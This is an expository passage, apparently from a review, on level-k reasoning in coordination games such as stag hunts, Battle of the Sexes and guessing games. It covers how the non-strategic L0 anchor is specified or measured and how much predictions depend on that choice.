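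Let *q* be the share of L1 players. With these payoffs, each player earns an average of 10 − 3*q* with one-way talk and 10 − 4*q*² with two-way talk. Two-way talk is better as long as *q* is below three quarters.

In Battle of the Sexes, an L1 sender announces her own favourite and plays it, and the receiver goes along. Higher levels do the same, so one-way talk should always produce coordination on the sender's favourite. The experiments that Ellingsen and Östling review fit this prediction well. In a 1989 experiment, one-way talk raised coordination from 48% to 95%, while two-way talk raised it only to 55%. Only 2% of senders in the one-way condition announced the option they liked less.

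The evidence from stag hunts is less consistent. In a 1992 experiment, pairs coordinated on the stag 0% of the time without talk, 53% with one-way talk and 91% with two-way talk. A 2005 experiment with different payoffs found 52% with one-way talk but only 34% with two-way talk. The most common plan in the later experiment was to announce the stag and then follow the partner's message. In the level-k model, only half of the L1 players would do that. A cognitive hierarchy model predicts it for players at L2 and above, because they still think their partner might be a truthful L0 player.

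Most of these experiments had subjects play the same game over several rounds, so the results mix first responses with learning. Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström later studied one-way messages in eight games without repetition (*How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*). Messages significantly affected beliefs and choices, and people used them both to coordinate and to deceive. Equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model together explained many of the regularities, but the behaviour of sophisticated senders was hard to reconcile with existing models.

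This theory depends mainly on its honest anchor. According to Ellingsen and Östling, if players had no preference at all for telling the truth, talk would have no effect in their model, contrary to the experimental evidence. *Let's talk it over* (Crawford, 2017) also applies level-k reasoning to talk before Battle of the Sexes. Ellingsen and Östling report from a 2007 version of their work that longer two-way conversations improve coordination in that game.

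### Estimating L0 from choices

Wright and Leyton-Brown let data decide what L0 does. They began with six simple considerations that might attract a non-strategic player to an option, which they call features, and calculated each one from the payoff table alone. In the stag hunt, the features give the following advice:

| Feature | Which option it favours | In the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmax payoff | The one with the best possible result | Stag (10 against 7) |
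| Maxmin payoff | The one with the best worst case | Hare (7 against 0) |
| Max symmetric | The one that pays most if both players choose it | Stag (10 against 7) |
| Minmin unfairness | Any that can lead to the smallest gap in payoffs | No advice (both can lead to equal payoffs) |
| Minimax regret | The one with the smallest possible regret | Hare (3 against 7) |
| Maxmax welfare | Any that can lead to the largest total payoff | Stag (20 against 14) |

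Regret here means how much more a player could have earned by choosing differently, given what her partner did.

In the simpler version of the model, each feature *f* gives an option a score *f*(*x*), which is positive if the feature favours the option and 0 if it does not. A feature that treats all options alike drops out. The probability that L0 chooses option *x* is then proportional to

*w*₀ + *w*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*) + …

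The weights *w* show how much each feature matters, and *w*₀ is the weight on choosing at random.

Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated the weights using combined data from ten experiments, with 142 games and 13,863 choices. They repeatedly fitted their models to nine tenths of the games and tested them on the remaining tenth. Four features gave the best predictions: maxmax, maxmin, max symmetric and unfairness. Adding either of the other two features improved the fit to the games used for estimation but worsened predictions for new games, a sign of overfitting.

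Replacing the uniform L0 with this four-feature version greatly improved the predictions of all three models tested: level-k, the cognitive hierarchy, and a cognitive hierarchy with logit errors. The version with errors still predicted best, but the other two improved more and ended up almost as accurate. This is a good sign, since Wright and Leyton-Brown had selected the features only for their effect on the version with errors. A larger model, which also accounts for how high each option scores on the same four features, improved predictions a little further.

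Fairness received by far the largest weight of the four features, and maxmax the second largest. Random choice received nearly half of the total. In the stag hunt, fairness does not distinguish the two actions, so these weights make L0 hunt stag with a probability of about 0.6 at most. That is below the threshold of 0.7, so an L1 player who best-responds to it hunts hare, as she does with a uniform L0. In heads or tails, none of the features distinguishes the options. Wright and Leyton-Brown deliberately left out names and positions, so their L0 chooses at random in this game and does not help explain focal points.

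They also estimated that 37% of players were L0 in the four-feature model and 65% in the larger one. They take this as strong evidence that many people play non-strategically, contrary to the usual view that L0 players exist only in other players' minds. But part of the increase may come from how the model separates the levels. When an opponent has two options, an L1 player who expects random play ranks her own options by the sum of their best and worst payoffs. The larger model also weights the best and worst payoffs most heavily, and almost equally, so some of the players it classifies as L0 could be L1 in the standard model.

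### Asking players to explain themselves

Researchers can't easily tell from choices alone whether someone followed a naive rule or reasoned about others. They can observe the starting point more directly by recording choices made before people have had time to think. In an experiment that Wright and Leyton-Brown describe, subjects in the guessing game could revise their number but did not know when time would run out, so they had reason to enter one quickly. The early guesses did not differ significantly from a uniform distribution. This supports the usual uniform L0 if a hurried first guess is an L0 choice, which the experimenters had to assume.

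Burchardi and Penczynski (2014), in *Out of your mind*, instead had players write down their reasoning and gave them a reason to do it well. Their "intra-team communication" method works like this:

1. The experimenter pairs subjects at random and anonymously into teams of two, who will share their earnings equally.
2. Each member enters a suggested decision and writes one message to persuade the other to adopt it.
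3. The two members see each other's suggestion and message at the same time.
4. Each enters a final decision, and the computer picks one of the two at random as the team's action.

Subjects write before they have seen anything from their teammate, so the message reflects their own thinking. It is also their only way to influence the teammate's decision, which gives them an incentive to explain themselves clearly. (Writing to persuade someone may make people think harder than they otherwise would, however.)

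Two research assistants then read the messages separately. At first they see only the messages and note the lowest level consistent with each one. If someone writes that the others will go for about 50 to 55, so the team should say 35, an assistant would record at least one step of reasoning and a starting belief of 52.5. The assistants then see the suggested numbers as well and note the highest level consistent with both. They leave a blank where a message is too vague, and afterwards they meet to settle their differences.

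Burchardi and Penczynski applied the method to the two-thirds guessing game and estimated that about a third of participants played non-strategically. Almost 60% of the strategic players started from exactly 50, and the strategic players' starting beliefs as a whole did not differ significantly from 50. The non-strategic players' choices were similar to what the strategic players imagined, and were not uniformly distributed.

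*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 72 students at the University of Virginia and found an average starting belief of 57.6, against 55.3 in the original data. The two sets of beliefs did not differ significantly. Both averages are significantly above 50 by the paper's test, though Burchardi and Penczynski's own analysis did not find this for the original data. The averages may be above 50 because the fraction two thirds in the rules draws people's attention to numbers near 67. The practical difference is small, since an L1 player who starts at 57.6 instead of 50 guesses about 38 instead of 33.

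Players' starting points vary, even though the average is near 50. Beliefs in the new data ranged from 0 to 100, and only 37% were exactly 50. A model with a single L0 for all players misses this variation.

Wang and colleagues classed 11 of the 72 students as clearly L0. These 11 students' suggestions averaged 49.8, which did not differ significantly from strategic players' beliefs about L0. This repeats the match in the original study, but a comparison of 11 choices with 35 beliefs could easily miss a real difference. The levels are also less certain than the starting beliefs. The assistants' lowest and highest estimates of a student's level agreed for only 28 of the 72 students. The assistants also already knew the level-k model, which may have made it easier for them to find levels in the messages.

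### A measured anchor in the 11–20 game

Wang and colleagues studied the 11–20 game with the same students. The choice of L0 matters much more in this game. In the original version, each player receives the amount they ask for, plus 20 if they ask for exactly one less than the other player. If L0 asks for 20, the next three levels therefore ask for 19, 18 and 17. When Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the game in 2012, 74% of their subjects chose one of those three numbers.

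Goeree, Louis and Zhang put the ten amounts into a row of boxes and awarded the bonus for choosing the box immediately to the left of the other player's. This let them rearrange the amounts without changing the steps of reasoning, as long as 20 stayed at the right-hand end.

| Version | Boxes from left to right | Level that chooses 19 if L0 chooses 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 | L1 |
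| Moderate | 14, 13, 12, 11, 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 20 | L5 |
| Extreme | 19, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 20 | L9 |

In the Extreme version, an L1 player who expects her opponent to choose 20 should choose 11, for a total of 31. L2 should choose 12, L3 should choose 13, and so on, so a player reaches 19 only at the ninth step. Yet the choices in the original experiment bunched at 19 and 20. It is implausible that many people reason nine steps ahead, and Goeree and colleagues took the result as evidence for their noisy introspection model.

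Wang and colleagues found the same bunching, but the messages suggested that some of the players who seemed to have taken nine steps of reasoning had taken none. They classed 31 of the 72 students as L0 in this game. Of those 31, only 12 (39%) suggested 20, eight suggested 19, and the rest suggested numbers between 18 and 12.

The measured choices also change what an L1 player should do. Against these 31 players, choosing 11 earns only about 18.7 on average, because fewer than half of them choose 20. The best response is now 19, so 19 becomes an L1 choice instead of an L9 choice. Nobody can undercut 19 in the leftmost box, so L2 chooses 20. But this result depends on very few people. Choosing 20 guarantees a payoff of 20, so 19 is better only if more than 5% of L0 players choose 18, which means at least two of the 31.

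A more serious difficulty is that L1 players respond to what they believe about L0, and in this game their beliefs were wrong. The assistants could identify a starting belief for 21 students, who on average put 70% of the weight on L0 choosing 20. Under that average belief, 11 is worth 25 and 19 is worth 21.1, so L1 goes back to choosing 11. Some individual beliefs could justify 19 after one step, but 13 of the 21 students expected L0 players always to choose 20, and for them 19 is still nine steps away.

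The messages also contain evidence of a simpler motive. The assistants recorded that 34 of the 47 students who chose 19 or 20 had mentioned securing a safe payoff. A player who chooses 19 for that reason is sure of almost the most she can guarantee herself, and she need not have thought about her opponent.

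## How much do predictions change when the starting point changes?

Measurements of L0 are rough, and players disagree about it, so a level-k prediction is more useful if it holds despite some error in L0. The amount of error that would change the prediction depends on the game, and in a stag hunt it depends on how close L0 is to one critical value.

### A switch at the threshold

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 10, 0 and 7, L0 chooses A, the stag, with probability *q*. An L1 player expects 10*q* from A and 7 from B, so she chooses A exactly when *q* is above 0.7, the threshold *p\**. An L2 player expects her partner to choose as L1 does, so she makes the same choice, and so does every higher level.

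| *q* | What L1 expects from A | Choice at L1 and above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.0 | B |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | B |
| 0.69 | 6.9 | B |
| 0.71 | 7.1 | A |

If *q*, the probability that L0 hunts stag, rises from 0.1 to 0.6, L0 goes from nearly always hunting hare to usually hunting stag, but the predictions for L1 and above stay the same. Those predictions all reverse when *q* rises from 0.69 to 0.71, a difference so small that a researcher would need thousands of observations of L0 play to detect it.

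The cognitive hierarchy model's predictions switch at the same point. If A is L1's best response to L0, an L2 player faces a mixture of L0 players and L1 players who choose A. A is a best response to both groups, and her expected payoff is an average over them, so A is also her best response to the mixture. The same reasoning applies to B and to every higher level. Camerer and colleagues give this argument for any level that plays an equilibrium strategy without randomising.

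If the mean level is 1.5, an L2 player thinks 40% of potential partners are L0 and 60% are L1. She therefore expects her partner to choose A with probability 0.28 when *q* is 0.69 and 0.88 when *q* is 0.71. The same change in *q* raises the predicted share of the whole population choosing A, including the L0 players, from 15% to 94%.

Errors make the switch more gradual for L1 players but hardly for anyone else. With logit errors and a precision of 0.5, an L1 player chooses A 49% of the time when *q* is 0.69 and 51% when it is 0.71, because the two options are worth almost the same to her. An L2 player who ignores those errors chooses A 3% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second. She is sure what her partner will do in both cases, so a tiny difference in L0 leads to a large difference in her expected payoffs.

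Each level copies the one below it only when the best reply to an action is the same action. In Battle of the Sexes, the best reply to a player who insists on her own favourite is to give way, so L1 players insist, L2 players give way, and the levels keep alternating.

### Why a uniform anchor selects the risk-dominant equilibrium

A uniform L0 sets *q* to one half, and this is enough to derive risk dominance in any symmetric game with two players, two options and two matching equilibria. Write *g* for what a player loses by switching alone from the A outcome, and *h* for what she loses by switching alone from the B outcome. Against an L0 partner, choosing A instead of B gains her *g* with probability *q* and costs her *h* with probability 1 − *q*. She therefore chooses A when

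*q·g* > (1 − *q*)*·h*, or equivalently *q* > *p\** = *h*/(*g* + *h*).

When *q* is one half, the condition becomes *g* > *h*. This is the same as *g*² > *h*², which is Harsanyi and Selten's comparison of the products of the two players' losses (9 against 49 in the running example).

Crawford and colleagues think this is a better reason to expect the risk-dominant outcome than the older argument, which assumes that players have slightly uncertain information about the payoffs. The level-k argument applies to the original game and doesn't require long chains of iterated dominance, which few people seem to perform. But it works only if *q* is one half, or at least on the same side of the threshold as one half, and a uniform L0 doesn't always guarantee that.

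Suppose the hare is worth only 4. The threshold falls to 0.4, A becomes risk-dominant, and an L1 player, who expects a random partner, chooses A because its expected payoff is 5. Suppose both players also have a third option, staying at home, which always pays 0 and leaves a partner who hunts stag with 0. A uniform L0 then chooses A only a third of the time, so A's expected payoff falls to 3.3 and L1 chooses the hare, as does every higher level. Adding an option that no player at L1 or above would take reverses the prediction, although A still risk-dominates B when only those two are compared.

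This lends some support to Wright and Leyton-Brown's objection that a uniform L0 picks terrible options as often as good ones. A researcher could delete obviously bad options before applying the uniform rule, but she would then need to specify how bad an option must be to be deleted, and that cutoff would become part of her L0.

### Why the guessing game is more forgiving

In the two-thirds guessing game, treat each player as aiming for two thirds of the others' average. If L0's average guess rises by *d*, the L*k* guess rises by (2/3)^*k* · *d*, so each extra step removes a third of the remaining difference. The average starting belief of 57.6 that Wang and colleagues measured has these effects:

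| Level | Guess if L0 averages 50 | Guess if L0 averages 57.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 33.3 | 38.4 | 5.1 |
| L2 | 22.2 | 25.6 | 3.4 |
| L3 | 14.8 | 17.1 | 2.3 |
| L5 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.0 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, the difference shrinks more slowly and never disappears. With a mean level of 1.5, an L2 player's predicted choice moves by 0.53*d* and an L3 player's by 0.48*d*. The most sophisticated players' choices still move by about 0.45*d*, because these players know 22% of the population is L0.

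A wrong L0 causes a different problem in this game because it can lead a researcher to misjudge a player's level. A player who guesses 22.2 is at level 2 if L0 guesses 50, but at level 1 if L0 guesses 33.3.

In some guessing games, a change in the starting point has a larger effect at each level of reasoning. When the target is four thirds of the average, for example, lowering L0's average guess from 50 to 40 lowers L1's guess by about 13 points and L2's by about 18. The difference stops growing only when guesses reach the upper limit of 100.

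Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, prove a general result that explains the contrast. The paper is mainly about people who overlook what others' actions reveal about private information, but it also examines level-k play from every possible L0. The result involves deleting a game's options in rounds. The first round deletes every option that is not a best response to any belief about how others will play, and each later round does the same, considering only beliefs about the options that remain. In games with finitely many options and types of player, an L*k* player's choice always survives *k* rounds whatever L0 is, so L0 only determines which of the surviving options the player picks.

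When players aim for two thirds of the others' average, the highest guess left after eliminating dominated guesses is 66.7 after one round, 44.4 after two and 1.7 after ten, so the starting point, L0, matters less with each step. In a stag hunt, each action is a best response to itself, so neither is ever eliminated, and the prediction still depends entirely on L0 after a hundred steps. Predictions for the Extreme 11–20 game are also sensitive to L0.

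### More partners, and whether they move together

So far *q* has been the probability that a single partner chooses A. Suppose now that the hare is worth 4 and that the stag hunt succeeds only if all *n* members of the group join. If an L1 player expects each of the others to choose A independently with probability *q*, the probability that they all do is *q*^(*n* − 1). She chooses A only if this is above 0.4.

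| Players | Chance that all the others choose A when *q* = 0.5 | *q* above which L1 chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.006% | 0.94 |

If L0 players choose uniformly at random, an L1 player with one partner has an expected payoff of 5 from A, so she chooses it. With two partners, that payoff falls to 2.5 and she chooses the hare. Higher-level players make the same choices as L1 in both cases. Camerer and colleagues use this kind of game to explain why larger groups more often end up in the worse equilibrium. At a mean level of 1.5, their model predicts that 89% of people choose A in pairs, but only 11% do in groups of three.

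But the player may not treat her two partners' choices as independent. She might imagine what a typical person in her position would do and assume that everyone will do the same, which makes her partners' choices perfectly correlated. She then puts the chance that both choose A at 0.5, so the expected payoff from A is again 5, and she chooses A however large the group is. Applying the uniform distribution to the group outcome instead of to each person gives the same result.

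Both of these players have a uniform L0, where each partner chooses A half the time. A complete L0 must also specify how the partners' choices are correlated, because *q* alone does not determine how likely it is that both, one or neither will choose A. If an L1 player believes her partners' choices are perfectly correlated with probability *r* and independent otherwise, the chance that both choose A is 0.25 + 0.25*r*, so she chooses A only if *r* is above 0.6. In the level-k model, correlation matters only at this first step, because an L2 player expects every L1 player to make the same choice.

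Correlation between partners' choices can also make L1 players more cautious. Suppose the hunt needs only one of the two partners and the hare is worth 6. If the partners choose independently, there is a 75% chance that at least one joins, so hunting stag is worth 7.5 on average and L1 players hunt stag. If their choices are perfectly correlated, the chance falls to 50%, so hunting stag is worth 5 on average and L1 players hunt hare.

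Crawford and colleagues raise this question with a bank run described by the economist Lawrence Summers. Each investor gains $1 by staying in if the bank survives, loses $10 by staying in if it fails, and gets nothing by withdrawing. Staying in is therefore worthwhile only if the bank has more than about a 91% chance of surviving. Summers expected a run if the bank needs every investor to stay, but thought the good outcome "much more robust" if it needs only two thirds of them.

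A uniform L0 predicts a run in both cases. The prediction changes if there are 30 investors and L0 stays in with probability 0.8. If the others decide independently, the chance that all 29 stay, as the first case requires, is about 0.2%. The chance that at least 19 stay, as the second requires, is about 98%. An L1 investor therefore withdraws in the first case and stays in the second, as Summers would expect. If she thinks the others move together, the chance that enough of them stay is 80% in either case, and she withdraws in both. Level-k reproduces Summers' distinction only if L1 believes that each investor is likely to stay and that their decisions are independent enough.

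Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2009), in *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, compared several models with people's first choices in the effort games of van Huyck and colleagues. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models fitted better when they assumed that people treat the other players' choices as perfectly correlated, rather than independent as in the standard versions. However, predicting the payoff-dominant equilibrium usually fitted better than either model, even when those models assumed correlation.

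### When players start from different places

The jump at the threshold is so abrupt partly because everyone has the same L0. If each player in the two-person stag hunt instead has her own *q* and assumes that others share it, each player at L1 or above chooses A when her *q* exceeds *p\**. The share choosing A is then the share of players whose *q* exceeds *p\**.

The average *q* can be a poor predictor of the share of players who hunt stag. If everyone in the running example has a *q* of 0.75, everyone hunts stag. If 60% of players have a *q* of 0.65 and the rest have 0.9, the average is still 0.75, but only 40% hunt stag.

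If *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share hunting stag is 1 − *p\**, which is 30% when the hare is worth 7 and 60% when it is worth 4. The predicted share then changes gradually with the payoffs instead of switching suddenly at one half, which is closer to what Dal Bó and colleagues found across eight experiments.

That result holds only if L2 players don't realise that starting points differ. If they know the spread, an L2 player in the running example expects 30% of L1 players to choose A, which is below the 70% she needs, so she hunts hare whatever her own *q* is. When the hare is worth 4, she expects 60% to choose A and needs only 40%, so she hunts stag. With an even spread, every L2 player chooses A exactly when 1 − *p\** exceeds *p\**, which is when A is risk-dominant. A population with equal numbers of L1 and L2 players would then hunt stag 15% of the time in the running example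 and 80% of the time when the hare is worth 4.

Letting *q* vary from person to person makes the model much harder to refute. A model with a single uniform L0 wrongly predicts the hare in Dal Bó and colleagues' game with a threshold of 0.69, where 73% of subjects first chose the stag. A model with varied starting points can fit that result by assuming that 73% of subjects had a *q* above 0.69, but it could fit any other percentage in the same way.

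The idea that players have different L0s can be tested by having the same people play several stag hunts with different thresholds. If a player's *q*, the probability she thinks L0 hunts stag, stays fixed, she should hunt stag in every game with a threshold below *q* and hare in every game with a threshold above it. Random errors around a shared L0 would also make choices change gradually with payoffs, but the same person would sometimes switch back and forth as the threshold rises.

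### Reporting a range instead of a point

A modeller who cannot defend one exact value of L0 can still report the values for which a conclusion holds. For players at L1 and above who share an L0, the stag hunts in this section give:

| Conclusion | When it holds |
|---|---|
| Pairs hunt hare when it is worth 7 | *q* below 0.7 |
| Pairs hunt stag when the hare is worth 4 | *q* above 0.4 |
| Adding a third player, who must also join, turns them from stag to hare (independent partners) | *q* between 0.4 and 0.63 |
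| The same (perfectly correlated partners) | Never |

Readers can then compare the range with any evidence they have about L0. The first conclusion holds both for a uniform L0 and for the one that Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated. The group-size prediction also holds for a uniform L0, but it fails if L0 hunts stag 65% of the time or if players expect their partners to all make the same choice.

A prediction that holds for a wide range of L0 behavior can still be wrong, but its failure is more informative. *Going... going... wrong* (Rasooly, 2021) illustrates this with an auction experiment. In one of its auctions, every bidder pays her bid, but only the highest bidder gets the item. If L0 bids at random, an L1 player bids 0 however much she values the item, because each extra unit she bids costs more than the improved chance of winning is worth. L2 players bid 1 and L3 players bid 2, except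 when they value the item very little. The subjects bid far more than this, and equilibrium predicted their bids much better.

Rasooly shows that the level-k predictions stay the same for any L0 that bids at least as aggressively as a random bidder, meaning that it is never more likely than a random bidder to bid a given amount or less. Replacing the random L0 with a more aggressive one therefore can't improve the model's fit. A less aggressive L0 might raise the predicted bids, but the only plausible non-strategic one that Rasooly could think of, bidding at random between 0 and one's own value, would make the predicted bids far too low in ordinary auctions, where only the winner pays. The condition is also stricter than necessary, because L1's bid of 0 would have been the best reply to the subjects' actual bids even though those bids do not satisfy it.

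## Does the model predict play when options differ in risk, or when players must take different roles?

With a uniform L0, the level-k model predicts that the share of people hunting stag in a two-player stag hunt drops suddenly as the threshold *p\** passes one half. Experimenters can test this prediction by having people play many stag hunts with different thresholds.

### Sixteen stag hunts

Dal Bó and colleagues ran such an experiment alongside their analysis of older data. Seventy students at Brown University made a choice in each of 16 stag hunts shown on one screen. Two stag hunters always earned 90 points each, and two hare hunters earned 60 each. The payoff for hunting stag alone ranged from 10 to 40, and the payoff for hunting hare while the partner hunted stag ranged from 25 to 85, so the threshold ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. The students repeated the task for 15 periods with a new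 partner each time, so only their first-period choices are initial responses.

| Threshold *p\** | Number of games | Level-k prediction | Hunted stag in period 1 | Hunted stag in period 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 to 0.32 | 3 | Stag | 83% | 96% |
| 0.38 to 0.47 | 5 | Stag | 68% | 71% |
| 0.53 to 0.67 | 4 | Hare | 48% | 21% |
| 0.80 to 0.91 | 4 | Hare | 48% | 23% |

The share of players hunting stag in their first choice fell gradually as the threshold approached one half, then levelled off a little below 50%, with no jump at one half. It was 59% in the game with a threshold of 0.47 and 43% in the game at 0.53, but 56% in the next game, at 0.55.

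Level-k correctly predicts the more popular option in 13 of the 16 games, but it does less well on individual choices. It matched about 63% of first-period choices, barely more than the 61% matched by simply predicting that everyone always hunts stag. Most of the misses came from games with a threshold above one half, where nearly half the students hunted stag even though no L1 player should.

Logit errors would smooth the drop, but they can't produce a majority of stag hunters when the threshold is above one half. In such a game an L1 player expects to earn less from the stag, so she chooses it by mistake less than half the time, and an L2 player does so even less often. Yet 60% of the 70 students hunted stag in the game with a threshold of 0.80. That could be chance in so small a sample, but chance is a poor explanation for the older experiment, where 73% of 90 subjects hunted stag at a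 threshold of 0.69.

Letting L1 players hold different beliefs about L0 improves the fit only partly. If their estimates of the chance that L0 hunts stag were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, an average of 63% would hunt stag in the eight games below one half and 27% in the eight above. The actual averages were 74% and 48%. To fit these numbers, most players would have to think L0 is more likely than not to hunt stag.

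The drop was much sharper after the students had gained experience. By the fifteenth period, 79% of choices matched the level-k prediction, while only 51% were for the stag. The model was designed to predict first choices, yet it did better after 14 rounds of feedback. Camerer and colleagues note that their model agrees with many experiments in which players tend towards the risk-dominant option, but this agreement supports their account of thinking only if the players had not yet learned from each other.

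Players also respond to something the threshold leaves out. In the older experiments, five payoff tables shared a threshold of 0.8, but the share of subjects who hunted stag in the first period ranged from 41% to 75%. Some subjects could expect to meet the same partner again, which may have encouraged them to take the risk. But four of the tables came from experiments that all used groups of eight and 75 rounds, and the share still ranged from 53% to 75% across those four. It was lowest in the table where a wrong choice cost the most relative to what a pair gained by hunting stag together.

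Students' choices also depended on the other games on the screen. Dal Bó and colleagues gave 68 further students only the game with a threshold of 0.62, and these students were significantly more likely to hunt stag in the first period than those who saw it as one of 16 games. Within the set of 16, students were more likely to hunt stag in a game if stag was less risky in the neighbouring games on the screen. A level-k model applied to each payoff table separately does not predict this effect.

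A version with five options provides another test. Dal Bó and colleagues took the game with a threshold of 0.4 and added three options between hare and stag, with payoffs in between. Against a partner who picks among all five at random, the options earn the following on average:

| Hare | Second option | Third option | Fourth option | Stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.6 | 60.2 | 63.8 | 64.2 | 60.0 |

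An L1 player should choose the fourth option. The best reply to that option is the same option, so every higher level should choose it too. Over the 15 periods, however, players chose one of the three middle options less than half the time. Learning can't easily explain this, because a group that started on the fourth option would have been in equilibrium and had no reason to leave. A uniform L0 seems to be the wrong starting point, perhaps because the corners of the table attract attention or because people compare the best outcome with the safest one and ignore the rest.

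### Choosing an effort level in a group

In the effort games of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, the level-k prediction can again depend on whether players think the others' choices are correlated. In the main version of the 1990 game, a player paid 10 cents for each extra unit of her own effort and earned 20 cents for each extra unit of the group's lowest effort.

Suppose an L1 player has 14 partners who choose independently and at random. The chance that none of them picks 1 is only 12%, so raising her effort from 1 to 2 costs 10 cents and earns back about 2 cents on average. She therefore chooses 1, and so does everyone at a higher level. Only 2% of the subjects chose 1 in the first round.

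Now suppose she thinks the others will all choose the same number, with each of the seven equally likely. Raising her effort from 3 to 4 increases her expected payoff, because the chance that the others choose at least 4 is four sevenths, but raising it from 4 to 5 does not, because the chance that they choose at least 5 is only three sevenths. She therefore chooses 4, as does every higher level. This prediction is closer to the data but still not very accurate, since 17% of subjects chose 4, while 32% chose 5 and 31% chose 7.

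The model does better in the main version of the median game that van Huyck and colleagues studied in 1991. An L1 player in that game expects a median of about 4 whether or not she thinks the others' choices are connected, so she chooses 4. This was also the most common first choice, made by 35% of subjects, while 28% chose 5 and 15% chose 7.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2009) found that payoff-dominant equilibrium with errors usually fitted these games best. It also fitted better than equilibrium models based on risk dominance or on the best worst-case payoff. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models usually fitted better than quantal response equilibrium or noisy introspection. In *Strategic Thinking* (2010), the same researchers, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, call payoff dominance's advantage over level-k and cognitive hierarchy models noticeable, but warn that the evidence is limited.

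Payoff dominance fit best even though fewer than a third of subjects chose 7 in either main version. The errors it predicts improve its fit. In the minimum game, a player who expects everyone else to choose 7 loses only 10 cents for each unit she falls short, so the model predicts many choices of 5 or 6 and few of 1. An independent L1 player's errors cluster around 1, at the wrong end of the scale. Payoff dominance's good relative fit therefore doesn't show that most people expected the best outcome.

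Assuming perfectly correlated choices tended to improve the fit, and Crawford and colleagues suggest this may be because people imagine one representative opponent, since keeping track of many separate ones is hard. They cite a 1998 study of guessing games by Teck-Hua Ho, Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt, in which models with highly correlated beliefs also fitted better.

### A stag hunt in a maze

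Writers often cite *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) as evidence that people coordinate by reasoning in levels. Six participants each played 40 rounds of a stag hunt. In each round, a participant and a computer-controlled hunter moved through a grid maze containing two rabbits, which stayed put, and a stag, which tried to escape. The stag moved first, then the participant, then the other hunter.

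A hunter who caught a rabbit got 10 points and ended the round. Catching the stag earned each hunter 20 points, but they had to close in on it together. Both lost a point each turn. One type of computer partner went for a rabbit unless both hunters were already close to the stag, and the other chased the stag even when a rabbit was nearby. Participants played alternating blocks of ten rounds, two with each type.

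In the model, a first-order hunter plans her route as if her partner wandered aimlessly, much like an L1 player. A second-order hunter plans against a first-order partner, and so on. The model calculates the value of each combination of positions, counting rewards that the hunter could reach later. Low-order hunters mostly head for the rabbits, while the highest-order hunters go for the stag even when their partner is far from it. In the one-shot stag hunt, more steps of reasoning never change the choice. The maze differs because hunters take turns and can see where their partner is going.

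Yoshida and colleagues compared 16 versions of the model. In eight, the participant always used the same order of reasoning, while in the other eight she inferred her partner's order from its moves and reasoned one step further, with a limit on how high she thought a partner's order could be. The versions with inference fitted much better, and the best had a limit of five. That limit partly reflects the design, since the more sophisticated computer partner used fifth-order reasoning and participants gained nothing by allowing for more.

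The results are good evidence that the participants adapted to their partners, but weak evidence about how strangers coordinate the first time they meet, because no participant had a human partner and everyone could watch the partner's moves over many rounds. The comparison also included only versions of the same recursive model. A participant who noticed that one partner tended to hunt stags and the other rabbits would have adapted too, without reasoning about how the partner reasoned.

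Yoshida and colleagues caution that their orders are not the same as the steps of thinking measured in one-shot games, where estimates are much lower. They also show that hunters who don't reason about their partner at all, but value their partner's rewards in the right way, can behave exactly like sophisticated selfish hunters. The two differ in that sophisticated hunters change their approach as they learn about a partner.

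Later work has similar limits as evidence about first play. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* calculates that the stag also becomes more attractive at higher levels when hunters perceive probabilities in a distorted way, but this result comes from the model, not from observing people. *New approaches to investigating social gestures in autism spectrum disorder* describes using the maze task to study how autistic people infer a partner's beliefs, again with a computer as the partner.

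### When one player must give way

In some games players coordinate by doing different things. Suppose two players each choose In or Out, and *a* is greater than 1:

| | In | Out |
|---|---|---|
| **In** | 0, 0 | *a*, 1 |
| **Out** | 1, *a* | 0, 0 |

This game is Battle of the Sexes with the actions renamed. Going In means insisting on one's favourite outcome, and staying Out means giving way.

With a uniform L0, L1 players go In for the larger prize and the levels then alternate, so odd levels go In and even levels stay Out. If nobody is actually L0 and *v* is the share of players at odd levels, a random pair coordinates when one player is at an odd level and the other at an even level, which has probability

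*v*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *v*)*v* = 2*v*(1 − *v*).

The game also has two equilibria in which one player goes In and the other stays Out. But two strangers with identical roles can't tell who should do which, so Crawford and colleagues compare level-k with the equilibrium in which both players go In with the same probability *p*. Players randomise only if the two options are worth the same. In earns (1 − *p*)*a* on average and Out earns *p*, so *p* must be *a*/(1 + *a*). The probability of coordinating is then

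2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2*a*/(1 + *a*)².

When *a* is 3, players in this equilibrium go In 75% of the time and coordinate in only 37.5% of pairs. Level-k players coordinate in 50% of pairs if half of them are at odd levels, and they then earn 1.00 on average, compared with 0.75 in equilibrium. Level-k players do better whenever *v* is between 1/(1 + *a*) and *a*/(1 + *a*) (25% and 75% in this example).

The shares estimated in other games fall in this range. For example, Costa-Gomes and Crawford's statistical estimates for their guessing games give a *v* of 62%, which implies a coordination rate of 47%. In the 1989 experiment on one-way talk, where the two prizes were 600 and 200 points, pairs who could not talk coordinated 48% of the time. That is much closer to the level-k figure than to 37.5%, although the subjects played repeatedly and may have learned from experience.

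Level-k players coordinate because some of them think one step further than others, not because they are trying to select an equilibrium. An L2 player expects an L1 player to insist on the larger prize, so she yields, as she would if she had seen the L1 player move first. This works only when the players' levels differ in the right way, since two L1 players both insist and two L2 players both yield. At best, half of all pairs coordinate, the same share as if everyone tossed a coin. That is still more than in an equilibrium where the larger prize tempts too many players to insist on it.

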